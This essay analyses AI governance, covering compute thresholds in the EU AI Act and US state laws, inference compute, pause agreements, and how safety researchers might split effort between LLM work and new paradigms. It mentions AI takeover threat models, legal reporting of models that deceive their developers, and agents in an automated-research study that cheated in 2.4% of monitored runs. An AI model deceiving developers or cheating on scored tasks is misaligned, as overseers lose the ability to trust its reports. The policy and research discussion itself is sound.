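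Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its provider persuades the European Commission otherwise. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. The provider must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold whose abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

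In 2024 the European Commission estimated that a training run at the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations cost tens of millions of euros, and said that a handful of companies developed such models (*General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, 2024). The largest runs now use more than ten times that much compute. In April, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would cross the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). Lawmakers amended other parts of the Act this year, but the threshold in the official text was still 10^25 as of 27 July (European Commission, *Article 51*). The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can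 now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

People who want to change the threshold disagree about whether to raise or lower it. France and Germany have pushed to raise it to ease the burden on local firms (Bertuzzi, 2025, in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). Raising it fits the Act's aim of covering models that match the state of the art, which keeps advancing. But someone worried about a fixed danger, such as help with making a known biological weapon, should want the threshold to fall as algorithms improve, so a single threshold can't serve both aims.

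### American thresholds

American rules mostly use 10^26 operations.

| Rule | Compute trigger | Who else it exempts | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations, or clusters above 10^20 operations a second | Clusters without fast networking | President Trump revoked it in 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 operations | Models costing under $100 million to train | The governor vetoed it |
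| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 operations | Developers with revenue under $500 million, from most duties | In force since January |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Similar to SB 53 | Developers must register by 1 January 2027 |

A cluster at the executive order's limit could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full speed. SB 53 counts compute from fine-tuning and other later training as well as from the original run, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027 (Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). Congress has not yet passed a comprehensive law.

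The Center for Data Innovation reports that New York's law originally also covered distilled models, which are trained on a stronger model's outputs. Legislators removed that provision in March 2026 to match California. The change makes compliance simpler, but the law no longer covers one of the easier ways to get a powerful model with little training compute.

California's law is also slow to adjust. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators removed a power to change the law's scope by regulation and replaced it with yearly recommendations. Meanwhile, the number of covered models will grow. JD Supra cites a projection that, if trends continue, about 30 models will exceed 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 will by the start of 2030.

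### Compute in company policies

AI companies' safety policies used compute mainly to decide when to test. OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework called for tests at every twofold increase in effective compute, and Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy called for them at every fourfold increase. Google DeepMind's 2024 Frontier Safety Framework aimed for tests at every sixfold increase. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues assume, those increases would take about four, seven and nine months.

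Effective compute includes gains from better algorithms, so these triggers were more reliable than a plain count of operations. They would still have failed after a paradigm shift, because nobody would know how to convert the new method's compute into the old method's. OpenAI and Google DeepMind dropped their multiples in 2025. Their newer policies call for testing frontier models in general, with special attention to unusual jumps in ability. Anthropic kept its fourfold figure in a 2024 revision, alongside a six-month time limit. At all three companies, ability tests rather than compute determine which safeguards a model needs.

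### How a fixed threshold loses its meaning

Suppose some dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations today, and that better algorithms cut the compute it needs to a third each year. After three years it needs

10^26 / 3³ = 10^26 / 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 operations

The training compute needed for the ability drops below the American threshold almost immediately and below the European one after about two years. This result depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* uses a slower rate, with efficiency doubling every 16 months, while Bengio and colleagues give a range of two- to sixfold improvement a year.

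| Efficiency gain | Compute needed after three years | Time to fall below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 16 months | 2.1 × 10^25 | 4.4 years |
| 2 times a year | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3 times a year | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 6 times a year | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 years |

Hardware also gets cheaper. If the price of computing falls 1.5-fold a year, a $100 million training run in the threefold case would cost about $1.1 million after three years.

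If scaling continues, it matters less that some models slip under the thresholds. At fivefold annual growth, the leading runs would be 125 times larger after three years, so the most capable models would stay far above both thresholds. The models that slipped under would have abilities the public had already been exposed to for three years. The main problem with a fixed threshold would then be that it covers too many models. It starts to miss the most dangerous models when compute no longer reliably indicates which ones they are.

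### A slowdown

A slowdown in compute growth would make fixed thresholds last longer. In Whitfill and colleagues' main model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. Algorithms would then improve about 1.7-fold a year instead of threefold, and the 27-fold decay would take six years. Legislators would have more time to update the threshold, and fewer new models would cross it each year.

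Smaller developers would also have time to catch up. With algorithms improving threefold a year and hardware 1.5-fold, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget could match the leader's present ability in about three years, or in about five if algorithms slowed as above. Under fast scaling, defenders would have far stronger models by then. In a slowdown, the defenders' lead would be smaller, and many of the developers catching up would have revenue below $500 million. Most of SB 53's duties would not apply to those developers even if their models passed 10^26 operations.

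### More computing after training

A more immediate problem for thresholds on training compute is that models can also become more capable by thinking for longer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the European, American and British regimes and found that none imposes duties based on the compute a model uses while answering. Ansari gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass. A model trained with only 10^24 might reach it by reasoning at length or by trying many answers and choosing the best.

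The shift to reinforcement learning is less of a problem because SB 53 counts it as training, and the EU's guidelines also count fine-tuning and synthetic data generation, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Thinking time is more of a problem because the user often decides how much to buy. A regulator could approve a model after testing it with $10 of computing per task, and a criminal group could later spend $10,000 on a single task.

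Someone who needs a great deal of computing for each attempt will usually have to rent it, so regulators might be able to work through cloud companies, which could check who their large customers are. Of the 20 ways of governing this kind of computing that Ansari examined, 15 already have some commercial technology to support them. But none would be adequate against a capable state running its own models, and cloud companies can't see what people do with open models on their own hardware. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on privacy far more than counting training runs does.

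Ansari concludes that training compute thresholds remain useful as a first screen. That seems right, since a first screen doesn't need to catch every case if regulators have another way to find the ones it misses.

### A paradigm that needs little compute

A new paradigm could put the most dangerous systems outside these laws. Byrnes's guess for brain-like AI is about 2 × 10^22 operations, which is 1/5,000 of the American threshold and 1/500 of the European one. It is even below the 10^23 operations that the Commission uses as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. The Commission could still designate such a model based on its abilities, but it would first have to know that the model existed.

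Stricter thresholds would not help much. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which would ban training runs above compute limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Only one would regulate runs as small as Byrnes's. It would cover runs starting at 10^22 operations and clusters of more than 16 H100s, a common AI chip. Sixteen H100s, which would be within the cluster limit, could finish his run in about two weeks at full speed.

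Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that knowing where all the large data centres are and what they are running would help governments only marginally, because so many groups could train such a system once the method was known. He considers regulation of the earlier stage, in which researchers play with toy models and publish the results, too unlikely to be worth discussing.

### Would a pause on large training runs backfire?

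In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a pause on giant AI experiments. Byrnes worries that a pause would backfire unless transformative AI is an LLM or something close to one. His worry rests on two claims in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*. The first is that, with better algorithms, GPT-4's scale or much less would be plenty for transformative AI. The second, which he calls a guess, is that scaling and the search for algorithms compete, so restricting one speeds up the other.

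He would rather persuade researchers to stop publishing ideas that could lead to transformative AI, and their managers to stop rewarding open publication. He doesn't expect this to delay transformative AI by much. He also worries that campaigns against LLMs help researchers who are looking for a replacement, since they can say they dislike LLMs too.

One reader replied that "LLMs or not" is too coarse a distinction. A transformer trained on different data or with a different objective might also become transformative, and a pause could still delay it if it needed a very large training run. Byrnes allows for something like this, since he thinks a pause might be good in some intermediate cases.

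The model by Whitfill and colleagues suggests another reply, that searching for new algorithms also takes computing power. A pause that reduced the supply of chips for experiments would slow that search. But a rule that only capped the size of a single run would leave those chips free for thousands of smaller experiments, which is what Byrnes fears. AI's growing role in research makes this worse, because companies could also use the spare chips to run more AI systems that do research.

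The design of a pause therefore matters. One version in Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* would stop all dedicated research into stronger AI and move the freed compute to safety research. For large companies, this would answer much of Byrnes's objection if inspectors could tell safety research from research into stronger AI. It would not address small groups with a few chips. Nobody has tried a pause of either kind, so we can only guess how strongly scaling and algorithmic research compete.

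### What pacing proposals assume about compute growth

Proposals to slow AI down have become more prominent this year. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the industry must slow down and asked for outside evaluators and an antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate on safety (Constantin, 2026, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). The AI Futures Project's "Plan A" would have the United States and China pause together from 2035 to 2040, with inspectors counting chips and auditing data centres.

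*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long such an agreement could last. One country starts six months behind the other. If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating after two years needs only 5.7 months. The leader then has less time to notice and respond, so it needs more monitoring. With Gan's illustrative values, monitoring becomes too expensive for the agreement to hold after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, still well short of Plan A's five years.

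These dates depend on Gan's assumption that computing power doubles every six months. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip sales double every nine months. At that rate, the growth that takes 18.9 months in the model would take about 28 months. If compute stopped growing, the follower's catch-up time would stop shrinking. A long pause could therefore be much easier to sustain if chip supply plateaued or the agreement limited new chips.

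A delay would also set a company back more if compute grew more slowly. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a company that starts a year late has four times as many chips, so it can repeat its original research path with an eighth of its compute instead of half and use the rest for safety or customers. If compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, repeating the path would take a fifth of its compute. If compute didn't grow at all, it would still take half.

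All of this assumes that large clusters are necessary. An agreement based on counting chips in data centres would give little protection against a method that needed only a few chips, however slowly the world's supply grew.

### Rules that do not depend on compute

Legal requirements can also depend on what an AI does. SB 53 requires developers to report deaths or injuries from a loss of control or from unauthorised access to a model's weights, any harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developers in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) says developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. New York allows 72 hours.

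These definitions would make sense for almost any kind of AI, but the duty to report applies only to developers whose models are trained with more than 10^26 operations. SB 53 would not require a small company to tell anyone if its brain-like AI deceived it. Legislators could fix this by extending incident reporting to every developer, which would add little work because most would have nothing to report.

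Tests of ability avoid having to choose a number of operations, and the EU's power to designate models already provides for them. But someone has to know which models to test. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which advocates compute thresholds as part of a pause, adds that such tests cannot address dangers nobody has thought of. It acknowledges that better algorithms would soon make any fixed threshold outdated and recommends that regulators be able to revise it quickly. Testers would also have to repeat their work as thinking time got cheaper, since a model that fails a task with little thinking time may succeed with more.

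Courts can order a company to pay for harm however it built its AI, even if no regulator identified the model in advance. Liability therefore gives developers a reason to be careful, including with systems that no law anticipated. But a company with $50 million can pay for only 5% of a $1 billion disaster, and nobody could collect damages after losing control to an AI. Developers would be least able to pay under a cheap new paradigm, where many of them might be small. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace noted in 2025 that newer US state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

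More intrusive measures are now under discussion. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November California officials proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories. Monitors could notice a new learning method long before it appeared in any count of training operations, as long as it was being developed in a laboratory they had the right to enter.

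## Dividing research effort when the path is uncertain

The people who fund and carry out AI safety research have to choose projects before they know whether the most dangerous AI will be a scaled-up LLM. They need to estimate how likely each possible future is and how much leverage they would have in it, meaning how much good a unit of effort would do if that future occurred.

Most published estimates compare early with late arrival of transformative AI, rather than LLMs with new paradigms. The two comparisons overlap, since LLMs will probably become transformative fairly soon or not at all. But transformative AI that arrives early could still come from a new paradigm, because Byrnes's range for one starts at five years.

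### When an hour of work is worth most

In an early analysis, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord gave one main reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may later learn that it was the wrong kind, or that other people would have done the work anyway. Ord thought research on a specific risk could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

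Other kinds of work are more useful if done early. A field heading in the wrong direction wastes less effort if it changes course sooner. People trained earlier have more years to use their skills, and an hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to be done in sequence, so it needs an early start no matter how many people join.

Ord therefore recommended a decade of mostly strategy, training and recruitment, followed by research on specific risks. He relied on surveys that gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 or 2050. His decade ended in 2024, so under his schedule the time for research on specific risks has come. He was right, at least for AI, that nearsightedness makes it hard to choose useful work far in advance. The transformer appeared three years after he wrote, and much of the technical work possible in 2014 would have suited other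 systems.

### Cotton-Barratt's two models

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that few people will have had time to prepare if human-level AI arrives early, which is a reason to work on that scenario even if it is unlikely. He compared a "soon" problem, in which human-level AI arrives within 20 years, with a "later" one, in which it takes 20 to 70 years.

His first model assumes that nobody knows how hard either problem is, even to within a factor of a thousand. Going from 10 to 100 researcher-years is then about as likely to solve it as going from 100 to 1,000. The chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total work r, so one extra unit of work adds an amount proportional to 1/r. The value of work on the soon problem (S) relative to the later one (L) is:

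v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of facing the problem, and n is how well people can aim today's work at it. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates. The last row is for the second model.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Foresight, soon to later | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
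| Total work by the deadline, later to soon | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work done so far, later to soon | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an hour on the soon problem is worth about three times as much as an hour on the other, even though the soon problem is less than a quarter as likely.

The second model assumes that work attracts more work, so that effort on each problem grows exponentially. If someone raises the amount done so far by 1%, the eventual total is also 1% higher. With logarithmic returns, the gain is

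k ln(1.01r) − k ln r = k ln 1.01

This is the same for any r, so the deadline no longer matters. What matters is how easily one person can add 1%, which depends on how much work people have already done, h:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S) = 0.22 × 3 = 0.66

Now an hour on the later problem is worth about 1.5 times as much as an hour on the sooner one. The models disagree because they assume different effects from an hour of work. In the first, it adds one hour to a total set by other people, which is ten times smaller for the sooner problem. In the second, it also leads to more hours of work, and the later problem has more time to benefit from them.

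Cotton-Barratt deliberately chose two extremes and expected the truth to lie between them. He concluded that the two kinds of work were of broadly similar value and leaned slightly towards doing more on early arrival. The estimates don't support a much stronger conclusion, because the first model's answer ranges from 0.12 to 153 depending on whose numbers one combines.

The probability ratio is probably the input that has changed most since 2015. With the other medians fixed, the second model also favours the soon problem once that ratio exceeds 1/3, which corresponds to a 25% chance that AI comes soon rather than later. Many forecasters now put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years well above that. Most of the dates people now argue about fall within those 20 years, so newer analyses compare dates within that period.

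### Comparing 2027, 2035 and 2045

Forethought's comparison of three dates for fully automated AI research, mentioned earlier, is the work of William MacAskill and Mia Taylor. Their 2035 case allows for a short AI winter after current methods reach their limits. For work against AI takeover, they multiply two quantities:

leverage = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without takeover

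Each of them estimated the second quantity as a product of four probabilities, all conditional on no takeover.

| What has to go right | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| No tiny group controls nearly everything | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| No other lasting catastrophe | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
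| Those values survive debate and bargaining | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
| Published product | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

MacAskill's totals are much lower than Taylor's, but the choice between dates depends only on the ratios. The advantage of 2035 over 2027, given earlier as 30% to 50%, is 29% on Taylor's numbers and 54% on MacAskill's. Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore need to cut it by about 1.3 or 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. (Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.157, not 0.14, which would reduce the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to about 75%.)

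The table only partly supports the note's emphasis on extreme concentration of power. That row improves by 5% to 8% between 2027 and 2035, while the two rows about values improve by 10% to 22%. Milder concentration of power also affects the values rows, but Taylor calls her numbers for them "illegible guesses" and MacAskill is particularly unsure about the last row. They add that they could easily have ranked 2027 first on a different day.

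The first quantity, the reduction in risk, depends on who is doing the work. Forethought finds it plausible that the 2027 case is the best target for experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately, because of how much they would reduce risk in that case. For funders, it favours dates closer to 2035, because new projects can't absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year or two, and a slower takeoff might let funders hire large numbers of human-level AI researchers. The effective altruism community has also grown by 10% to 25% a year, which would multiply its resources two to six times over eight years.

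These comparisons leave out how likely each date is. If someone considers the 2027 case half as likely as the 2035 one, the required risk reductions double, to about 2.6 and 3.1 points. The end of 2027 is also only a year away, so a project has to produce results within months to help in that case.

For work on improving a future without takeover, Forethought tentatively favours 2045, because people are more likely to avoid takeover if they have longer to prepare. Some of that work, such as building a safety research community in China, has to start now.

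### Planning for a wide range of dates

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. Even forecasters known for short timelines have wide ranges. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, gives a 28% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually all mental work during the current American presidential term, 35% for the next term and 13% for the one after. By his estimates, someone who planned only for the most likely term would be wrong about two times in three.

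Ord used to think there was no time for another book, since a book takes about five years to have much effect. But he puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within five years at one in five, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. He makes the same point about founding research fields and training students. If someone's best option before considering AI takes five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that it will still be the best about half the time after taking AI into account.

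He thinks governments do too little to prepare for early arrival. People who already work on AI risk, by contrast, may be betting on early arrival instead of hedging against it, though he isn't sure because nobody can see everything the field is working on.

In *What timelines to act on* (spring 2026), Delaney accepts wide ranges but suggests planning around the 30th percentile, the date by which one gives transformative AI a 30% chance of arriving. For Kokotajlo that is early 2029. For Ord it is about 2033, drawing a straight line between his 20% chance within five years and his median, though the two define the event slightly differently. Delaney leans early mainly because, if AI arrives soon, fewer people will have had time to help and researchers can better predict what the AI will be like. It is less clear what anyone should be doing now if AI comes from a new paradigm after a deep AI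 winter.

Another of Delaney's considerations is that effort usually matters most when the outcome is in doubt, which can favor preparing for either early or late arrival, depending on how dangerous someone thinks AI is. In a common model, an S-shaped curve relates effort to the chance of success p, and the value of a little more effort is proportional to p(1 − p). Suppose people have a 50% chance of avoiding catastrophe if AI arrives early and a 90% chance if it arrives late. Effort then matters about 2.8 times as much in the early case (0.25/0.09). A pessimist might put those chances at 10% and 50%, which makes effort matter about 2.8 times as much in the late case. So two people could agree on the dates and on early arrival being more dangerous, but still sensibly prepare for different decades.

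In *Timelines to what?*, Levin (2026) asks when people will make the most important decisions about AI. Those decisions may come well before or after AI passes any particular milestone. Levin takes starting shares from Greenblatt, multiplies them by guesses about leverage, and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage multiplier | Product | Final share |
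|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

This result depends heavily on the multipliers, which turn the least important period into the most important one. If that period's multiplier were 1 instead of 3, its final share would be 20% instead of 44%. Levin adapted the multipliers from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 survey and says they may be totally wrong.

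The example in the post is a two-year master's degree that starts in January 2027, makes someone 40% more effective afterwards and stops mattering after 2036. Without the multipliers, skipping the degree scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 and taking it scores 1.4 × 45 = 63. With the multipliers, skipping it scores 87 and taking it scores 61. The answer changes once the first multiplier exceeds 1.2, so even mild confidence that the next two years are special is enough reason to skip the degree.

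The same adjustment weakens Ord's case for the book. If the one-in-five chance of early arrival counts three times as much, the book keeps 0.8/(0.6 + 0.8), or 57%, of its value instead of 80%. But many people's best project is more than twice as good as their next best, so it could still be the better choice after a cut of this size.

### A toy model of transfer

None of these models accounts for whether work on one kind of AI helps with another. A toy model with invented numbers shows that this can matter as much as the probabilities.

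Suppose the scaling case has a weight of 2/3 and the new-paradigm case has a weight of 1/3. These match the contributions to total risk, 0.06 and 0.03, in the invented example near the start. The field spends a share x of its effort on LLM safety and the rest on general work, such as agent foundations. General work helps only if a new paradigm arrives. A fraction t of LLM work carries over, so an hour of it does t times as much for the new paradigm as an hour of general work. With logarithmic returns, the total value is:

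V = (2/3) ln x + (1/3) ln(1 − x + tx)

At the best division, moving an hour from one kind of work to the other changes nothing:

(2/3)/x = (1/3)(1 − t) / (1 − (1 − t)x)

Solving for x gives

x = (2/3)/(1 − t)

up to a maximum of 1. The last column below shows how much the field loses by putting everything into LLM work. A loss of 5% means that a well-divided field could have done as well with 5% less effort.

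| Transfer t | Best share for LLM work | Loss from doing only LLM work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | Unlimited, as nothing prepares for the new paradigm |
| 0.05 | 70% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 74% | 18% |
| 0.2 | 83% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 95% | 0.3% |
| 1/3 or more | 100% | None |

The new paradigm should get the equivalent of a third of the field's effort, matching its weight. When a fifth of LLM work carries over (t = 0.2), half of that third comes from LLM work and half from general work. Once t reaches 1/3, LLM work provides all of it. More generally, all effort should go to LLM work once t is at least as large as the new paradigm's weight. If that weight were only 10%, a t of 0.1 would be enough.

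Concentrating on LLMs is therefore compatible with taking new paradigms seriously, but only if a fair amount of the work transfers. The last change of method suggests that problem statements and general techniques carry over better than detailed findings, but nobody has measured t. Uncertainty about t lowers the best share for LLM work. If t is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, that share is about 76%, compared with 83% if t is known to be 0.2, because the field loses far more by doing too little general work when nothing transfers than by doing too much when a lot does.

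The best share for LLM work also depends on how useful general work is. Researchers who have never seen the new AI may choose less useful problems. If general work turns out half as useful as they assumed, an hour of LLM work does 40% as much for the new paradigm as an hour of general work, instead of 20%, and the best share rises from 83% to 100%. But the model also assumes that general work is useless in the scaling case. If it were a fifth as useful there as LLM work, the best share at t = 0.2 would fall to 75%, and if it were half as useful, to 50%.

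The model leaves out work people have already done, differences in talent, and the possibility that safety research speeds up dangerous AI. It also treats all future work as happening at once, so nobody can learn something and change direction. The assumption that returns are logarithmic may also be wrong. Cotton-Barratt warns that the results of his own models depend heavily on it, and here it makes complete neglect infinitely bad.

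### Robust work and hedges

Some work, such as better security for critical computers and mandatory incident reporting, is useful whichever kind of AI arrives. Other work is a hedge that helps in one case and does little in the others. For example, designing a reward function for brain-like AI is a hedge against Byrnes being right.

Elmore (2025), in *Enough about AI timelines*, argues that a strong plan should not depend on small changes in a forecast. Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of leading models until it is safe to continue, and considers such a pause a good plan for almost any timeline. But a plan can work regardless of when advanced AI arrives and still depend on what kind of AI it is, as Byrnes's objection to a pause on large training runs shows. Anyone who calls a plan robust should therefore check it against different kinds of AI as well as different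 dates.

A hedge can be a better choice than robust work, even if the hedge will probably turn out to be useless. Suppose a general security project is worth 3 whether scaling continues or a new paradigm arrives, while a theory project is worth 12 if a new paradigm arrives and nothing otherwise. If the chance of a new paradigm is one in three, the theory project is worth 4 on average, compared with 3 for the security project.

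It is hard to find people to work on hedges because the work will probably turn out to be useless. Cotton-Barratt pointed out in 2015 that it is difficult to ask people to spend 20 years on work that will very probably look like a waste afterwards. He was worried that people would neglect the possibility that AI might arrive early. Today the same reluctance could discourage people from preparing for a new paradigm, since LLM research produces publishable results within months.

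Having many projects doesn't help much if they all depend on the same assumption. If 20 research agendas each had a 20% chance of solving the problem, and their chances were independent, at least one would succeed with 99% probability. Now suppose each has a 30% chance if the first dangerous AI is an LLM and none otherwise. If the chance of an LLM is two in three, each agenda still has a 20% chance on its own, but the chance that at least one succeeds can't exceed 67%.

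Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, argued that funders should value an agenda partly for relying on plausible assumptions that other groups neglect. She used this argument to defend the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's controversial mathematics. She listed AI moderately similar to existing systems, less popular learning algorithms and AI built from many separate modules as possibilities neglected at the time. She also suggested screening out poor proposals and then choosing grants by lottery, which would reduce the influence of reviewers' shared tastes.

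A lottery can only fund proposals that people submit, though. If nearly every applicant works on LLMs, a funder who wants a hedge has to seek out researchers working on other approaches.

### Switching later

A common argument for working on LLMs first is option value, the value of being able to change plans later. Delaney notes that people who prepare for early AI can turn to later scenarios if AI doesn't arrive early, but people who prepare for 2045 can't recover the lost time if it arrives in 2028. Ord estimates that someone who spends the next five years preparing for early arrival has an 80% chance of still having time to switch.

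The argument works best for tasks that a larger team could finish faster, and it fails for research whose steps must be done in order. Suppose a theory requires three advances, each taking four years and building on the one before. A team that starts now finishes at the end of 2038, around Ord's median date. If it first spends five years on LLMs, it finishes at the end of 2043, and hiring more people in 2031 won't speed it up.

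Researchers disagree about how much safety work must be done serially. In his 2014 essay, Ord was least certain about this kind of work. Business examples suggested that serial projects needed a head start of a couple of years at most, but new theories may take much longer. Tests and software tools are usually easier than theory to divide among many people.

Researchers also need a signal that it is time to switch. Greenblatt expects years of notice, but Byrnes expects two years at most, which would be too short for the hypothetical theory team to complete its first step. People may also fail to switch when they should, because their skills, jobs and reputations depend on LLMs.

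If ten people keep working on new learning methods, they can recognise a serious candidate when one appears and train others to work on it, which preserves the option of a larger group. This is a stronger argument for having some specialists than for having many.

### Leaving unfinished work to AI researchers

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Nesov, 2025) gives another reason to start slow research now. Even if people can't finish a theory in time, they can direct AIs to continue it. Without a partly developed theory, people would have to rely more on the AIs' judgement about what is worth studying. Nesov thinks this applies especially to agent foundations, which might otherwise take decades to become practical.

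Readers objected that someone has to give the AI researchers computing power, and company leaders may not care about an unfashionable theory. Another reader replied that outsiders can run their own projects as long as at least one leading company sells access to its models. But companies might stop selling access to their best models, and if progress accelerates, outsiders who are 90 days behind could be using something like GPT-2 while the leaders have GPT-4. The AI also has to be trustworthy, which is what the theory was meant to ensure.

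One reader guessed that short timelines still cut the value of slow research by a factor of ten, mainly because the same people could do more urgent work. A mistaken theory could also mislead the AI researchers. Suppose people have an even chance of finishing a theory in time, and an AI handover preserves a tenth of its value if they don't. The possible handover then raises the theory's expected value only from 0.50 to 0.55. If a handover preserved half the value, the expected value would be 0.75. Nesov's argument therefore makes much difference only if the handover is fairly effective.

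Two experiments with AI agents doing research give some idea of how well this might work. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents based on Claude to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The score was the share of the performance gap between the two models that the training closed. Two of the human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning earlier methods. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents improved much faster when people gave each one a different direction to explore, because otherwise they soon converged on a few ideas.

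In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found less benefit from human guidance. Their agents worked on ten problems, such as deception and flattery, that existing benchmarks can measure. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each but no chance to revise their ideas after seeing results. Starting an agent from one of the human ideas did not improve its performance.

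Nesov could still be right, because both groups of agents had read the same human research before they started. The experiment compared human and AI choices of direction, but did not test what agents could do without earlier work. A partial theory could still be valuable as part of what they read. Together, the two experiments suggest that people can help by spreading agents across different approaches, but that giving each agent a detailed plan may add little.

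Both experiments also used problems that can be scored automatically, and agent foundations has no such problems. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on a larger model with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4% of the runs they monitored, and they cite an argument that AI researchers can be dangerous when people can't reliably check the work, which is true of an incomplete theory.

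Automated AI researchers might not remove the need for consecutive steps either. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes how limits on dividing up research could slow or prevent an explosion in technological progress. Adding more copies of an AI researcher doesn't make it possible to take the third step before the second. But each copy could become better at choosing experiments, so a step that takes people four years might take much less.

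If a handover is likely, people should start with the work that AI will find hardest to speed up. One reader of Nesov's post gave the example of research on ageing, which needs decades of measurements that no amount of later intelligence can recreate. Long records of how deployed AI systems behave might be similar for AI safety. Ways of checking theories would also help, since AIs doing research may produce far more theories than people can judge. Large programming projects can often wait until AI makes them much easier.

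### One person's choice and the field's

Delaney suggests that people at leading AI companies and in important government jobs should focus on very early arrival, and school pupils on later dates, even if they all agree about the probabilities. Someone with influence today may not have it in ten years, and a 16-year-old can do little before 2029. A field can cover both cases without anyone splitting their time.

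Which work a researcher should choose also depends on what others are working on. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of the field's effort goes to LLMs. In the toy model, an extra hour of general work is then worth 9.5 times as much as an extra hour of LLM work if nothing transfers, and 1.4 times as much if t is 0.2. If t is 0.4, the hour of general work is worth less than the hour of LLM work. If researchers consider only which future is more likely, they will all choose LLMs, and the field will do too little general work unless transfer is high.

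Personal fit can easily outweigh a factor of 1.4. At t = 0.2, a skilled LLM experimenter who would be half as productive at theory should keep working on LLMs, while a student equally suited to both should choose theory.
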